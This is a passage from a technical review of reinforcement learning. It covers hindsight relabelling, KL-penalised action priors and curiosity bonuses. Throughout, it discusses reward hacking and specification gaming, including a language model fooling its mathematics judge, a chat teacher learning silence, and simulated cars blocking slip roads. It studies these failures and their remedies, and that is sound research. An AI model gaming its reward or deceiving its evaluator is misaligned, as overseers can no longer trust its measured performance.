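Recent work on learning from fixed recordings addresses luck more directly. These learners often take their training goals from later in the same recording, which is a form of relabelling. *Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (2025) describes a standard test, a maze where black holes send the agent to a random exit and one of the exits is a dead end. Bae, Hwang and colleagues argue in *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that existing methods still rely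 too much on lucky recordings in such environments. Their planner avoids any step that has led to a dead end in the recordings. This cautious rule could also exclude a risky step that nearly always succeeds.

### A fixed reward and a changing mixture

Relabelling leaves the reward rule unchanged but changes the mixture of goals and outcomes in training. In a deterministic environment, this can change the best policy only for a limited learner, which has to compromise between goals. The same is true of a curriculum's starting points. Relabelling gives more weight to the goals the learner happens to reach, and *Hindsight Planner* (2024) warns that these may not be the tasks people care about. Relabelling can also improve the mixture. Ding's relabelled runs covered 14 of 18 kinds of task, while the successful runs covered 11.

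The learner can't collect relabelled rewards by acting, because they exist only in its memory. But it can still act on the inflated values they produce, and so choose a risky route over a better one.

Unlike a bad starting guess, this error persists for as long as new relabelled copies are added. If the designer stops relabelling late in training and deletes the old copies, the gamble's estimate should fall back to 0.1. The learner would keep trying the gamble until then, so it would soon collect the failures needed to correct the estimate.

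Practising many goals may make a learner pay more attention to the goal it is given. In one of Xu and colleagues' simulated tasks, a robot told to close a microwave kept handling a mug instead, and relabelling these attempts with other instructions earned it reward for doing so. By the end of training, it closed the microwave 94 per cent of the time and no longer reached for the mug when told to close the microwave. But following the stated goal helps only if the designer states the right one. For example, a CoinRun learner whose goal is "the right-hand end" will still run past a coin that has moved.

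## Action priors: a hint or a second objective?

An action prior influences which actions the learner tries, whereas hindsight relabelling works on attempts it has already made. The prior can remain a hint or become a second objective, depending on how long it is applied and whether rewards can outweigh it.

Suppose the designer of the key-and-door grid believes that moving left is rarely useful. From the least binding to the most, the designer could:

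- make left rare among the random moves the learner uses to explore;
- start the learner with a policy that rarely moves left, and let training change it;
- apply a KL penalty for departing from the prior throughout training;
- remove left from the available moves altogether (a mask).

### Learning a prior from earlier tasks

A designer can write a prior by hand or extract one from tasks that other learners have already solved. Biza, Wang and colleagues (2021) took the second approach in *Action Priors for Large Action Spaces in Robotics*, using 16 block-stacking tasks for a simulated robot arm. At each step the arm could pick up or put down a block at any of 8,100 points, and only the finished structure earned a reward.

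For each task, the researchers took policies that had learned the other 15 tasks by imitation and trained a network to predict which actions at least one of those policies would choose. A Q-learner was then trained on the remaining task. It usually took the action with the highest estimated value, but when it explored, it picked at random from the actions the network rated above a threshold.

With this prior, the learner succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time on 14 of the 16 tasks. A learner that explored with completely random actions did so on 3, and one that explored only where there were objects did so on 4. A fairly low threshold for the prior worked best, probably because a new task may need actions that were merely plausible in earlier ones.

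*Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues, 2020) trained the prior and the policy together but withheld some information from the prior. A simulated walker had to push a box to one target and then walk to another. A prior given only information about the walker's joints learned to move around. One also given information about the box learned to push it around, and the learner with that prior improved fastest. A prior given all the information just copies the policy, so it adds little. These learners had a KL penalty throughout training, which can change what the best policy is.

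### The best policy under a KL penalty

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities, p, are from the prior's, q:

KL = p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂) + …

It is zero when the two match, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. If the actions in a state have values Q₁, Q₂ and so on, and the penalty has weight α, the learner maximises

p₁Q₁ + p₂Q₂ + … − α × KL

A slight increase in p₁ changes this total at the rate Q₁ − α log(p₁/q₁) − α. Under the best policy the rate must be the same for every action, or the learner could gain by moving probability from one action to another. Call the shared rate c. Solving for p₁ gives

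p₁ = q₁ × e^(Q₁/α) × e^(−(c + α)/α)

The last factor is the same for every action, so its only job is to make the probabilities add up to 1:

p₁ = q₁e^(Q₁/α) / [q₁e^(Q₁/α) + q₂e^(Q₂/α) + …]

The best policy therefore gives each action a probability proportional to its prior probability times exp(value / penalty weight). The same formula holds in longer tasks if each action's value includes future rewards minus future penalties.

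Take two actions worth 1 and 0, with prior probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99.

| Penalty weight | Probability of the better action under the best policy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |

With a KL weight of 0.5, the reward function gives 1 for the better action and 0 for the other, yet the best policy under the combined objective takes the worse action 93 per cent of the time. More training can't correct this, just as it can't correct the effect of a lasting imitation loss. The learner is in effect rewarded for behaving like the prior, and Tirumala and colleagues note that the KL term can count as a shaping reward. Unlike a potential-based bonus, the KL term doesn't cancel out over an attempt.

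A small weight can still impose a strong penalty, because the formula depends on the value divided by the weight. If the better action were worth only 0.2, a weight of 0.1 would bring its probability back down to 7 per cent.

### Which priors wear off

A mask sets an action's prior probability to 0, so the formula gives 0 however much the action is worth. Suppose the designer masks every move that takes the learner further from the goal, but the learner needs a key that lies in the other direction. It never gets the key, and its return stays at 0. It can't learn from experience that the mask is wrong, because it never makes the move that would show this.

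Masks are safe when the designer is certain an action is never needed, as with illegal moves in Go, but riskier when that certainty comes from old tasks. Biza and colleagues describe earlier work by Sherstov and Stone, who removed every action that had not been best in any previous task. This sped up learning in grid mazes, but the agent could not have solved a new task that needed one of the removed actions.

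A prior used only for exploration behaves differently. Suppose a Q-learner explores on a tenth of its moves, and the prior picks the best action on 1 per cent of those. The learner tries that action about once in every 1,000 visits to the state, compared with once in 40 if it explored by choosing evenly among four actions. Learning is slow, but each try improves the estimate of the action's value. Once that estimate is the highest, the learner takes the action on nearly every visit. Q-learning is off-policy, so it doesn't learn to imitate the prior, and the prior has no direct influence after exploration ends.

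This assumes that the prior gives every action some chance of being chosen. In the block-stacking experiments, the threshold excluded many actions from exploration, so the learner could try them only if its network happened to rate them highest. Biza and colleagues considered adding completely random actions as a safeguard, but found that they made exploration less successful.

A starting policy is harder to overcome than an exploration prior, but rewards can eventually override it if the learner still tries the better action, as in Geodesic's toy model.

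The learner can also work out when to stop using a prior. *SFP* (Bagatella, Christen and Hilliges, 2022) drew each action from either a fixed prior or the learner's policy, and used the prior less often in states where the policy's actions had higher estimated values. The prior depended only on past actions, not the state. Trained on recordings of simple reaching movements, it produced long, directed movements that covered 96 per cent of an empty room, compared with 33 per cent for uniformly random actions.

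It also sped up learning on tasks unlike the recorded one. Priors conditioned on the state did slightly better on the recorded task, reaching, but could fail on unfamiliar tasks because the recordings contained no similar states. Neither kind could supply a skill missing from the recordings, such as grasping.

### A lasting prior as a restraint

The case against a lasting penalty assumes that the reward is correct. If the reward has a loophole, a policy that stays close to trusted behaviour may be better than one that earns the most reward. This is a main reason for the KL penalty in training language models on human preferences, where the reward comes from a model of what people prefer. That model is most reliable on answers like the ones it was trained on.

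The formula shows when this works. Suppose an ordinary action earns 0, while a real discovery and a hack each earn 1. The discovery has a prior probability of 1 per cent, and the hack has a prior probability of one in a million. With a weight of 0.1, the best policy makes the discovery 99.5 per cent of the time and hacks about 0.01 per cent of the time. If the hack earns 2 instead, the best policy hacks 69 per cent of the time.

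The penalty depends on how unusual an action is under the prior, not on whether the designer would approve of it. It separates hacks from discoveries only if hacks are much rarer under the prior than discoveries and don't earn much more reward. A strong penalty for departing from human play would also have discouraged the unfamiliar variations that AlphaGo Zero came to prefer.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a general limit of this kind for language models whose answers are marked by an automatic checker. Suppose the checker accepts two answers, one of which is wrong. The training records look the same whichever one it is, so making the second answer rarer removes a hack in one case and a correct answer in the other. No method that relies only on the policy and the checker, including a penalty on changes to the policy, can guarantee fewer hacks without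 losing correct answers.

But the designer may know something that isn't built into the checker. If the prior describes people who would never cheat, its low probabilities for cheating are evidence. The case for a lasting prior depends on that evidence being reliable.

### Imitating people who can be trusted

In practice the prior is a model trained to predict what trusted people do. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that the difference between predicting those people and acting as they would undermines the restraint. In an unfamiliar situation, a predictor that accounts for its own uncertainty must give some probability to actions those people would never take. Reinforcement learning can then make those actions common. The risk is greatest for behaviours that are simple to describe, such as getting as much reward as possible, because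 such a predictor is slow to rule them out.

The proof is for an idealised predictor that considers all computable ways of behaving and halves a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length. For any program that acts like the trusted people, there is a second that does the same until some unprecedented event, then does whatever earns the most reward. If the second program is 20 bits longer, it starts with about a millionth of the first one's weight. Both make identical predictions until the event happens, so no amount of earlier data can separate them.

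A learner that switches to maximising reward after the event therefore incurs a total KL divergence of at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats, over all later steps. At a penalty weight of 0.1, the total penalty is at most 1.4, while the switch could bring a reward of 1 on every later step. This holds however careful the people were. More data about them helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this improvement is extremely slow.

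The researchers tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student in a chat, and another played the teacher. They trained the teacher with rewards that were higher when the student's replies sounded positive, and capped its total KL from the original model over each conversation. With a cap of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which scored a neutral 0.5. Starting the silence used much of the 20 nats, but continuing it added little KL because by then the original model also predicted silence.

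A cap of 10 nats weakened the habit without removing it. Ten nats is roughly enough to turn a 1 in 22,000 chance into a certainty, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would behave this way. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original model's conversations to the 10-nat teacher's 85 per cent of the time, and to the 20-nat teacher's 89 per cent of the time.

This supports the claim that a learner can amplify a simple habit with little penalty if its prior didn't rule that habit out. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test whether reward-maximising behaviour is usually simple. The evidence also comes from only seven training runs, one of which they discarded because the teacher had earned too little reward.

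Their remedy is a more cautious prior. It gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of the trusted people gives it, and the leftover probability goes to asking a person for help. If the true model is among the plausible ones, a learner that stays close to this prior is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the people themselves. But nobody yet has a practical way to compute the prior, and it would also stop the learner from doing some things better than people can.

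### Small chances of enormous rewards

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, raise a separate objection that holds even if the prior perfectly copies trusted behaviour. They split the reward into what the designer wants plus an error, and ask how often the error is very large. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are rare, but much more common than in a bell curve.

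Suppose the chance that an answer's error exceeds t is 1/t³ under the prior. The learner raises this chance to 10/t and otherwise behaves as before. These answers then add at least 10 to its average reward. The cost in KL falls towards zero as t grows:

| Size of error, t | Chance under the prior | Chance after training | KL cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
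| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

In the last row, the learner acts almost exactly like the prior and is no more useful, but its measured reward has risen by at least 10. If the error had a light tail instead, with probability e^(−t) of exceeding t, the same change would require about 10 nats in every row.

Kwa and colleagues also prove a result in favour of the penalty. If errors are light-tailed and unrelated to real quality, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the penalty raises real quality without limit. They examined two open reward models and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for high-scoring nonsense, but the text they found was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would have added over 13 nats to the penalty and less than 0.03 to the reward.

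The heavy-tailed failure is therefore possible, but these models don't clearly show it. It can't happen with a bounded reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. It also requires training to find the extreme answers, and a learner that samples a million answers almost certainly won't see one with a chance of 1 in 10¹⁸.

The good result depends on errors being unrelated to quality, but they probably are related. Kwa and colleagues suggest this is why earlier experiments found real quality falling as training raised measured reward. Heavy tails aren't needed to explain the teacher's silence either, since its reward for each reply lay between 0 and 1.

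### Comparing the states a policy reaches

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that the penalty should compare how often the learned policy and a trusted policy reach each combination of state and action. The usual penalty compares only the actions they choose. For example, a policy for treating diabetes might give slightly less insulin than the trusted policy at every step. Its actions would look almost the same, but over time the patient's glucose would move far outside the healthy range.

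They also replace KL with chi-squared, a measure that grows much faster when a policy does something the prior almost never does. In the heavy-tailed example above, chi-squared rises from about 10,000 in the first row to 100 million in the last, while KL falls. The change of measure matters in its own right because, as Kwa and colleagues point out, KL has the same weakness when used to compare states.

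The learner then maximises

return on the written reward − σ × √(1 − r²) × √(chi-squared)

Here r is the correlation between the written reward and the true reward, which is what the designer wants, and σ is the standard deviation of the written reward. Both are measured on the trusted policy's behaviour. The penalty's weight is 0.8σ when r is 0.6 and zero when r is 1. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a policy that scores higher than the trusted policy on this objective also earns a higher true reward.

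In one test, the written reward was the average speed of traffic, and self-driving cars learned to block a motorway's slip roads so that the traffic already on it could move freely. The table gives the true reward in four simulated tasks; a higher reward is better.

| Task | Trusted policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
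| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Even the ordinary KL penalty prevented the collapse in every row, which is good evidence that a lasting prior can restrain specification gaming. Comparing states accounts for most of the improvement with insulin, while the tomato task needed both changes. But the table uses the best penalty weight for each method, and finding that weight requires the true reward, which a designer doesn't normally have. Comparing states also makes no difference for a chatbot that gives a single reply, because its actions can't lead it into new states, though it should matter more for agents that take many steps.

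*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) takes the idea further by training against the worst true reward that fits an assumed correlation with the written reward. When the written reward is scaled to a standard deviation of 1 and the assumed correlation is 0.3, the penalty has a relative weight of about 3.2, compared with 0.95 in Laidlaw and colleagues' version. The learner had better worst-case performance in every environment tested.

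The assumed correlation doesn't limit how bad outcomes could be in states the trusted policy never visits, so a fully cautious learner would avoid those states altogether. A prior strong enough to guard against the worst case therefore becomes an action mask, forbidding the actions that lead to those states.

### When to lift the penalty

Recent practice has partly moved away from a lasting penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that the penalty slows training and that some developers now leave it out when fixed rules check the answers. Others keep it but periodically replace the prior with the current policy.

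These resets gradually remove the restraint. If each stage reaches its best policy, it multiplies the probabilities by e^(Q/α) again, so five stages at a weight of 0.5 have the same effect as one at 0.1. In the two-action example, the probability of the better action rises from 7 per cent to 99.6 per cent. A hack with the same reward and the same prior probability would become just as likely.

Ackermann and colleagues found that resets can still improve results by leading the learner to policies where small changes barely affect the reward. Their theory suggests the reward tends to be more accurate for such policies. They then dropped the KL penalty and steered training towards these policies directly, which worked better than the penalty across their language-model tests. In one case, this kept a model from fooling the judge that marked its mathematics. They don't show that the method avoids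 wide regions where the reward is wrong.

To decide how strong a prior should be, a designer needs information about real success that the reward doesn't contain. Moya and colleagues got this information from audits, which check whether a sample of the accepted answers is correct. Using the audit results to adjust training reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers, including in a test with a language model.

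The designer could also use audits to decide when to lift a prior. The designer would lower the penalty in steps and, after each one, check a sample of the behaviour that had become much more common than under the prior. The penalty could fall again if most of the sample were real improvement, but if most of it were hacking, the designer would have to repair the reward first.

A controlled test could use tasks that each contain a known hack and a known better method, and vary how much reward each earns and how rare it is under the prior. Researchers would compare fixed penalties, fading penalties and penalties on states, and keep training well after the reward stopped rising. If hacks usually earned less than good methods of the same rarity, one fixed weight could block most hacks while allowing most improvements. If hacks earned as much or more, no weight would do both, and researchers should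 reduce the penalty only as fast as audits can check the new behaviour.

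## Curiosity bonuses: is rewarding exploration a change to the reward?

An action prior favours actions that the designer expects to be useful. A curiosity bonus requires less knowledge. The designer assumes only that unfamiliar situations are worth visiting, and has the learner generate an extra reward whenever it meets one. The task's own reward stays as it was, but the learner trains on the sum

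r = e + i

where e is the task's reward and i is the intrinsic reward. Reward shaping uses the same kind of sum, and here too the learner can collect the extra part without doing the task. Rewarding curiosity is therefore a change to the reward, unless the designer takes a further step to stop the bonus from affecting the final policy. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, also treats intrinsic motivation as a kind of shaping that changes during training.

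### Three measures of novelty

The simplest bonus depends on how often the learner has visited a state:

i = 1/√n(s)

Here n(s) is the number of visits to state s. The agent earns a bonus of 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth. Counting visits works on a small grid, but in a video game the same screen may never appear twice, so nearly every count would be 1.

Prediction error avoids counting. The learner trains a network to predict what it will observe next, and earns a bonus for being wrong:

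i = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

Here x is the current observation, a is the action, and φ(x′) is a list of numbers summarising the next observation. The network predicts that list as f(x, a), and the bars and the square mean that the differences between the two lists are squared and added up. The bonus is small in familiar places because the network has already been trained on them.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, proposed a third measure:

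i = ‖g(x) − f(x)‖²

Here f is a network with fixed random weights, and g is a second network trained to copy f's outputs. Those outputs are arbitrary, but g can copy them well only for observations like those it has trained on, so a large error is a sign that the observation is novel.

Even a small bonus can change the best policy. Suppose the counts restart with every attempt, so that each square in the key-and-door grid earns a bonus on the first visit. With gamma at 0.99, a learner can reach the goal in ten moves, or tour thirty different squares and finish at the goal. The tour lowers the discounted value of the goal from 0.914 to 0.747, but the twenty extra squares add about 16.5 times the bonus. The tour is therefore better once the bonus exceeds about 0.01, a hundredth of the goal's reward. If the counts instead run throughout training, the bonus eventually fades.

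### What curiosity can do alone

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 environments with prediction error as the only reward. In about three-quarters of the Atari games, the better of their two main versions scored higher than random play. In *Breakout*, knocking out bricks creates patterns the agent hasn't seen, so a curious agent scores points without aiming to. They suggest that game designers use novelty to guide players, which would make games unusually well suited to curious learners. In a few games, such as *Ice Hockey*, curious agents did worse than random play.

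They also put an agent in a nine-room maze with a reward of 1 in the room furthest from the start. The agent did not find the goal in any trial with the task's reward alone, but it typically learned to reach it every time when they added a curiosity bonus.

### The television

In the same maze, Burda and colleagues then put a television on a wall and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The agent could never predict the next picture, so changing the channel kept earning a bonus. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training.

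Suppose a television displays 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the bonus is the squared error of the learner's prediction. The best prediction is 0.5, which gives an error of 0.25 however long the learner practises. With gamma at 0.99, watching forever has a return of 25. If the designer multiplies the bonus by 0.01, that return falls to 0.25, less than the 0.91 for reaching a goal ten moves away. The best policy is then to go to the goal, but a learner that has never found the goal has no estimate of its return to compare with the 0.25.

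Burda and colleagues built the television because they hadn't seen the problem in ordinary games. Two months later, in their random-network study, they found it in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Their version of the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action, so an agent at the edge of a room couldn't predict whether its next step would take it into another room. The agent trained on prediction error went back and forth between two rooms. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, *Pokémon* has a similar trap because its bushes are visually noisy.

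The table gives average final scores from the random-network study.

| Game | Task reward only | With prediction error | With random-network bonus | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| *Private Eye* | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| *Venture* | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| *Solaris* | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
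| *Pitfall* | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a bonus based on prediction error scored lower than no bonus, while the random-network bonus more than tripled the score. The random network always gives the same output for the same picture, so the agent gets no bonus merely because the next picture is unpredictable.

But this agent also got distracted. Once it had collected the rewards it could reliably reach, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or stepped between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that these moments keep earning a bonus because they are hard to survive and so stay rare in the agent's experience. The agent was also bad at long-term planning. The first level has four keys and six doors, and opening a door uses up a key. To reach the last room, the agent has to leave two easy doors shut, even though opening them would bring an immediate reward.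 The bonus gave it too little reason to save its keys.

### A searched reward and a reset button

Singh, Lewis and Barto's argument for separate rewards suggests that a designer could search for an intrinsic reward instead of guessing one. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, did this with a plan published before the search began. Each candidate reward gave the learner four needs, for seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, and opening or closing something. The needs start at 0.5, can grow over time, and shrink when the matching event occurs. The intrinsic reward is the fall in a weighted total:

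drive = w₁ × need₁² + w₂ × need₂² + w₃ × need₃² + w₄ × need₄²

i = drive before the move − drive after it

This form usefully limits how much a learner can gain from its needs. With the weights the search selected, the drive starts at 0.64, and the learner can't gain more than that in a whole attempt, so endless circling like the bicycle's would earn nothing more.

One search sampled mostly near candidates that had worked, and another drew the same number at random. Together they took 1,560 training runs on two small MiniGrid tasks. Metoyer then tested the selected rewards on those tasks and on a new one, KeyCorridor, in which the agent must find a key in a side room. The figures are success rates averaged over all of training, in 20 runs each.

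| Reward | DoorKey (used in search) | UnlockPickup (used in search) | KeyCorridor (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Bonus for novelty within an attempt | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| Selected by random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
| Selected by concentrated search | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |
| Needs designed by hand | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 |

The searched rewards clearly helped, including on a task the search had never used. On KeyCorridor, the hand-designed reward did better still, with learners solving the task in all 20 runs, compared with 4 for the best searched reward. It had three needs. One was for exploring, and on this task the other two responded only to picking up a key and to opening the locked door. On UnlockPickup, where its needs responded to general events, it did much worse than the searched rewards. Metoyer didn't separate the effect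 of the specific events from other differences, but specific knowledge probably explains much of the hand-designed reward's success on KeyCorridor.

For the last test, Metoyer retrained learners on DoorKey with the best concentrated-search reward, but changed an action that had done nothing so that it set every need to zero. Taking that action gave the learner the whole drive as reward. Average success fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of runs that solved the task fell from 20 to 4. The new average was also below the 0.286 for learners with no bonus, though those learners came from a different set of runs.

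Pressing the button is not better than solving the task, because a learner could press it once, collect 0.64, and then fetch the key and go to the goal. Over thirty moves, the needs would grow back so little that the learner would lose less than 0.01. Late in training, the learners pressed the button on only 7.9 per cent of moves, compared with 14.3 per cent for a policy that picks evenly among seven actions. A more likely explanation is that the button removed the hints, because picking up the key and opening the door no longer earn anything once it has emptied the needs. This would leave the learner with only the task's reward, though it doesn't explain why it did worse than learners that never had a bonus.

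A search can reject only rewards that fail during the search. Metoyer recommends including any exploit the designer can anticipate, such as a reset, but this doesn't protect against exploits nobody has thought of.

### Two good rewards with a bad sum

A language model can supply knowledge that a novelty bonus lacks. For Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, the test was *NetHack*, a long and dangerous dungeon game that describes many events in short text messages. They showed Llama 2, an open language model, pairs of these messages and asked which it preferred. They then trained a reward so that the chance of preferring message 1 was

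e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two messages. To stop an agent from repeating one pleasing event, they reduced the reward each time the same message came up again in an attempt.

Agents trained on this reward alone scored higher in the game than agents trained on the score itself. They killed more monsters and lived longer, while the score-trained agents rushed down to levels they couldn't survive. On a task that rewards only finding a character called the oracle, agents trained on both the intrinsic reward and the task's reward succeeded about 30 per cent of the time. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations.

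Klissarov and colleagues also report "misalignment by composition": an intrinsic reward that led to sensible play on its own could, when added to a task's reward, keep the agent from doing the task as intended. Testing a bonus by itself is therefore not enough to approve it. A success rate may also miss the problem, because it measures how often the agent got the reward, not how it got it.

### Fading the bonus and taking it back

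One repair is to multiply the bonus by a weight that falls to zero before training ends, so that only the task's reward counts from then on. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tried this with the random-network bonus in *Montezuma's Revenge*, with the weight reaching zero halfway through training. The learners did well early on, but their scores dropped quickly as the weight neared zero and never recovered, apparently because the learners still needed the bonus to reach the rewards.

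A second repair keeps the bonus throughout but deducts it at the end of each attempt. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, pay the bonus as usual for all but the last of N moves. The last intrinsic reward is then

−[i₀/gamma^(N−1) + i₁/gamma^(N−2) + … + i_(N−2)/gamma]

The divisions undo the discounting, so the intrinsic rewards add up to zero. Partway through an attempt, the learner still faces the deduction for bonuses it has already collected, but it can't change that amount, and any further bonus will cancel out. The best policies therefore stay the same, provided the bonus for a move doesn't depend on later moves.

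The long delay is deliberate, because a learner that quickly found out the bonus was worthless would stop following it. But a large deduction at the end of an attempt also makes the end look bad, and in many tasks the goal is at the end. Forbes and colleagues therefore subtract the average bonus from each one, so that a typical bonus is about zero.

They tested this on DoorKey with a count-based bonus, using three settings meant to change the best policy rarely, sometimes and often. Each cell gives the millions of training steps needed and the average length of an attempt afterwards.

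| First-visit bonus and gamma | Task reward only | Plain bonus | Bonus deducted at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005, 0.99 | 2.95; 35.9 moves | 1.46; 37.3 moves | 1.67; 36.4 moves |
| 0.02, 0.995 | Not learned | 2.88; 60.5 moves | 1.67; 51.8 moves |
| 0.025, 0.995 | Not learned | 6.07; 62.0 moves | 1.26; 51.2 moves |

Subtracting the average slowed learning slightly when the bonus was small, but it sped up learning and shortened the routes when the bonus was larger. Without the subtraction, the learner failed in both of the harder settings.

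The deduction can become very large in long attempts. If every move earns a bonus of 0.01 and gamma is 0.99, the deduction is about 1.7 after 100 moves and about 23,000 after 1,000, because the formula divides the early bonuses by a very small number. In the later tests on *Montezuma's Revenge*, learners with this repair never earned any task reward. Forbes and colleagues also tried deducting each bonus a fixed number of moves after paying it. A delay of one move worked best, but it still did worse than the plain bonus.

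Their newer method corrects the bonus only where it would change the learner's choice. The learner keeps separate value estimates for the task's reward and the bonus. If an action looks worse than the current policy on the task's reward but better on the sum of the two, the method lowers that action's bonus until the action looks worse on the sum too. Before the learner has found any task reward, no action looks worse on the task's reward, so the method doesn't lower any bonus. One version applied the correction gradually over training and beat the plain random-network bonus in *Montezuma's Revenge*, with 20 runs of each. The proof assumes accurate value estimates and a learner that has converged, but the estimates are least accurate early in training.

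### Rewarding what the learner has found out

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, object to cancelling curiosity at the end of an attempt, because what a learner has found out doesn't lose its value then. They attach the potential to everything the learner has experienced so far, instead of to its present state:

i = gamma × φ(experience after the move) − φ(experience before it)

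Suppose a machine has 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10, and φ is the number of different levers the learner has tried. If gamma is 0.9 and the learner has tried 20 levers, the bonus is 0.9 × 21 − 20 = −1.1 for pulling a new lever and 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2 for pulling an old one. The bonus favours new levers until the learner has tried all 100, after which it is −10 for every pull and no longer favours any lever. In the experiment, this bonus made the learner try more levers, and it still settled on the right one. A bonus for varied recent pulls made it keep switching between the right lever and others.

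The guarantee requires that φ never falls and has an upper limit. Such a quantity must eventually almost stop rising, and then it can give one policy almost no advantage over another. Lidayan and colleagues prove that, for any chosen margin, there is a point in training after which any policy that is best on the sum is within that margin of the best on the task's reward. The theorem doesn't specify when that point comes. With 100 levers it comes soon, but in a game with millions of different situations, φ might keep rising throughout any practical training run.

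Exploration bonuses have been tested on Mountain Car, where a car has to back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. Rewarding distance from the bottom of the valley helped the car get further up at first, but it later avoided the goal to collect more bonuses. Using that distance as an ordinary potential preserved the best policy but didn't help, perhaps because the car lost its bonus whenever it rolled back. When the potential was the greatest distance reached so far, the car learned to reach the goal sooner than with no bonus.

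Prediction error doesn't meet the condition, because it rises and falls. Lidayan and colleagues suggest splitting it into two parts. One is an ordinary potential based on a fixed network's error, which attracts the learner to unusual places. The other is the best accuracy the learner's own predictions have reached on a fixed set of examples. Watching a television can't keep raising that accuracy, so the learner can't keep getting a bonus for it.

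### Discounting chance

Another way to handle the television is to estimate how much of the error is due to chance and subtract it. For the television that shows 0 or 1, the average squared error and the variance are both 0.25, so a learner that estimates the variance correctly gets no bonus on average. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) tested this in MiniGrid, with an action that filled about half of the learner's view with random numbers. Making this action available greatly reduced the number of states explored by a learner using plain prediction error, but barely affected a learner using the corrected bonus.

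Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, ask instead whether an outcome can be explained afterwards. If you bet on a six and lose, you couldn't have predicted the loss, but you can work out that the die showed another number, which fully explains the loss if you know the rules. Their learner trains one network to extract the unpredictable part of what happened and another to reconstruct the outcome from it. The bonus is the reconstruction error plus a term that discourages the first network from passing on anything the learner could have predicted. This method improved exploration in *Montezuma's Revenge* when the game repeated actions at random, and didn't harm it otherwise.

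Excluding randomness from the bonus makes it a better measure of what there is to learn, but much of what a learner could learn is useless. For example, a curious learner could spend its whole training memorising a very long film on a television, because the film becomes predictable once memorised.

### Exploring with a separate policy

The designer can avoid adding the bonus to the task's reward by training two policies. The designer trains an exploring policy on the bonus and stores its moves in a replay memory. A task policy then learns from that memory with an off-policy algorithm such as Q-learning, using only the task's reward. The bonus affects what is in the memory but isn't included in the task policy's values. It doesn't matter if the exploring policy learns to watch television, since the designer doesn't intend to use that policy for the task.

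The explorer can still waste time. If it spends 99 per cent of its moves at the television, only one in a hundred is of much use to the task policy. The task policy may also overestimate the value of actions that the explorer never tried, which is the problem that the margin term solved in Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations. Letting the task policy act in some attempts would correct these estimates but reduce exploration.

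A simpler version trains one policy in two stages, first with curiosity alone and then with the task's reward alone. Burda and colleagues cite evidence that such pre-training can make later learning much faster. Curiosity supplies a starting policy, and training on the task should correct any bad habits under the same conditions as it would for other starting policies.

### Go-Explore's hidden hint

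*First return, then explore* (2020) describes a family of algorithms called Go-Explore, which search without paying a bonus:

1. Keep an archive of states the learner has reached, with the best route to each.
2. Choose a promising state from the archive.
3. Go back to it, with little or no exploration on the way.
4. Explore from there, and add any new kind of state to the archive.

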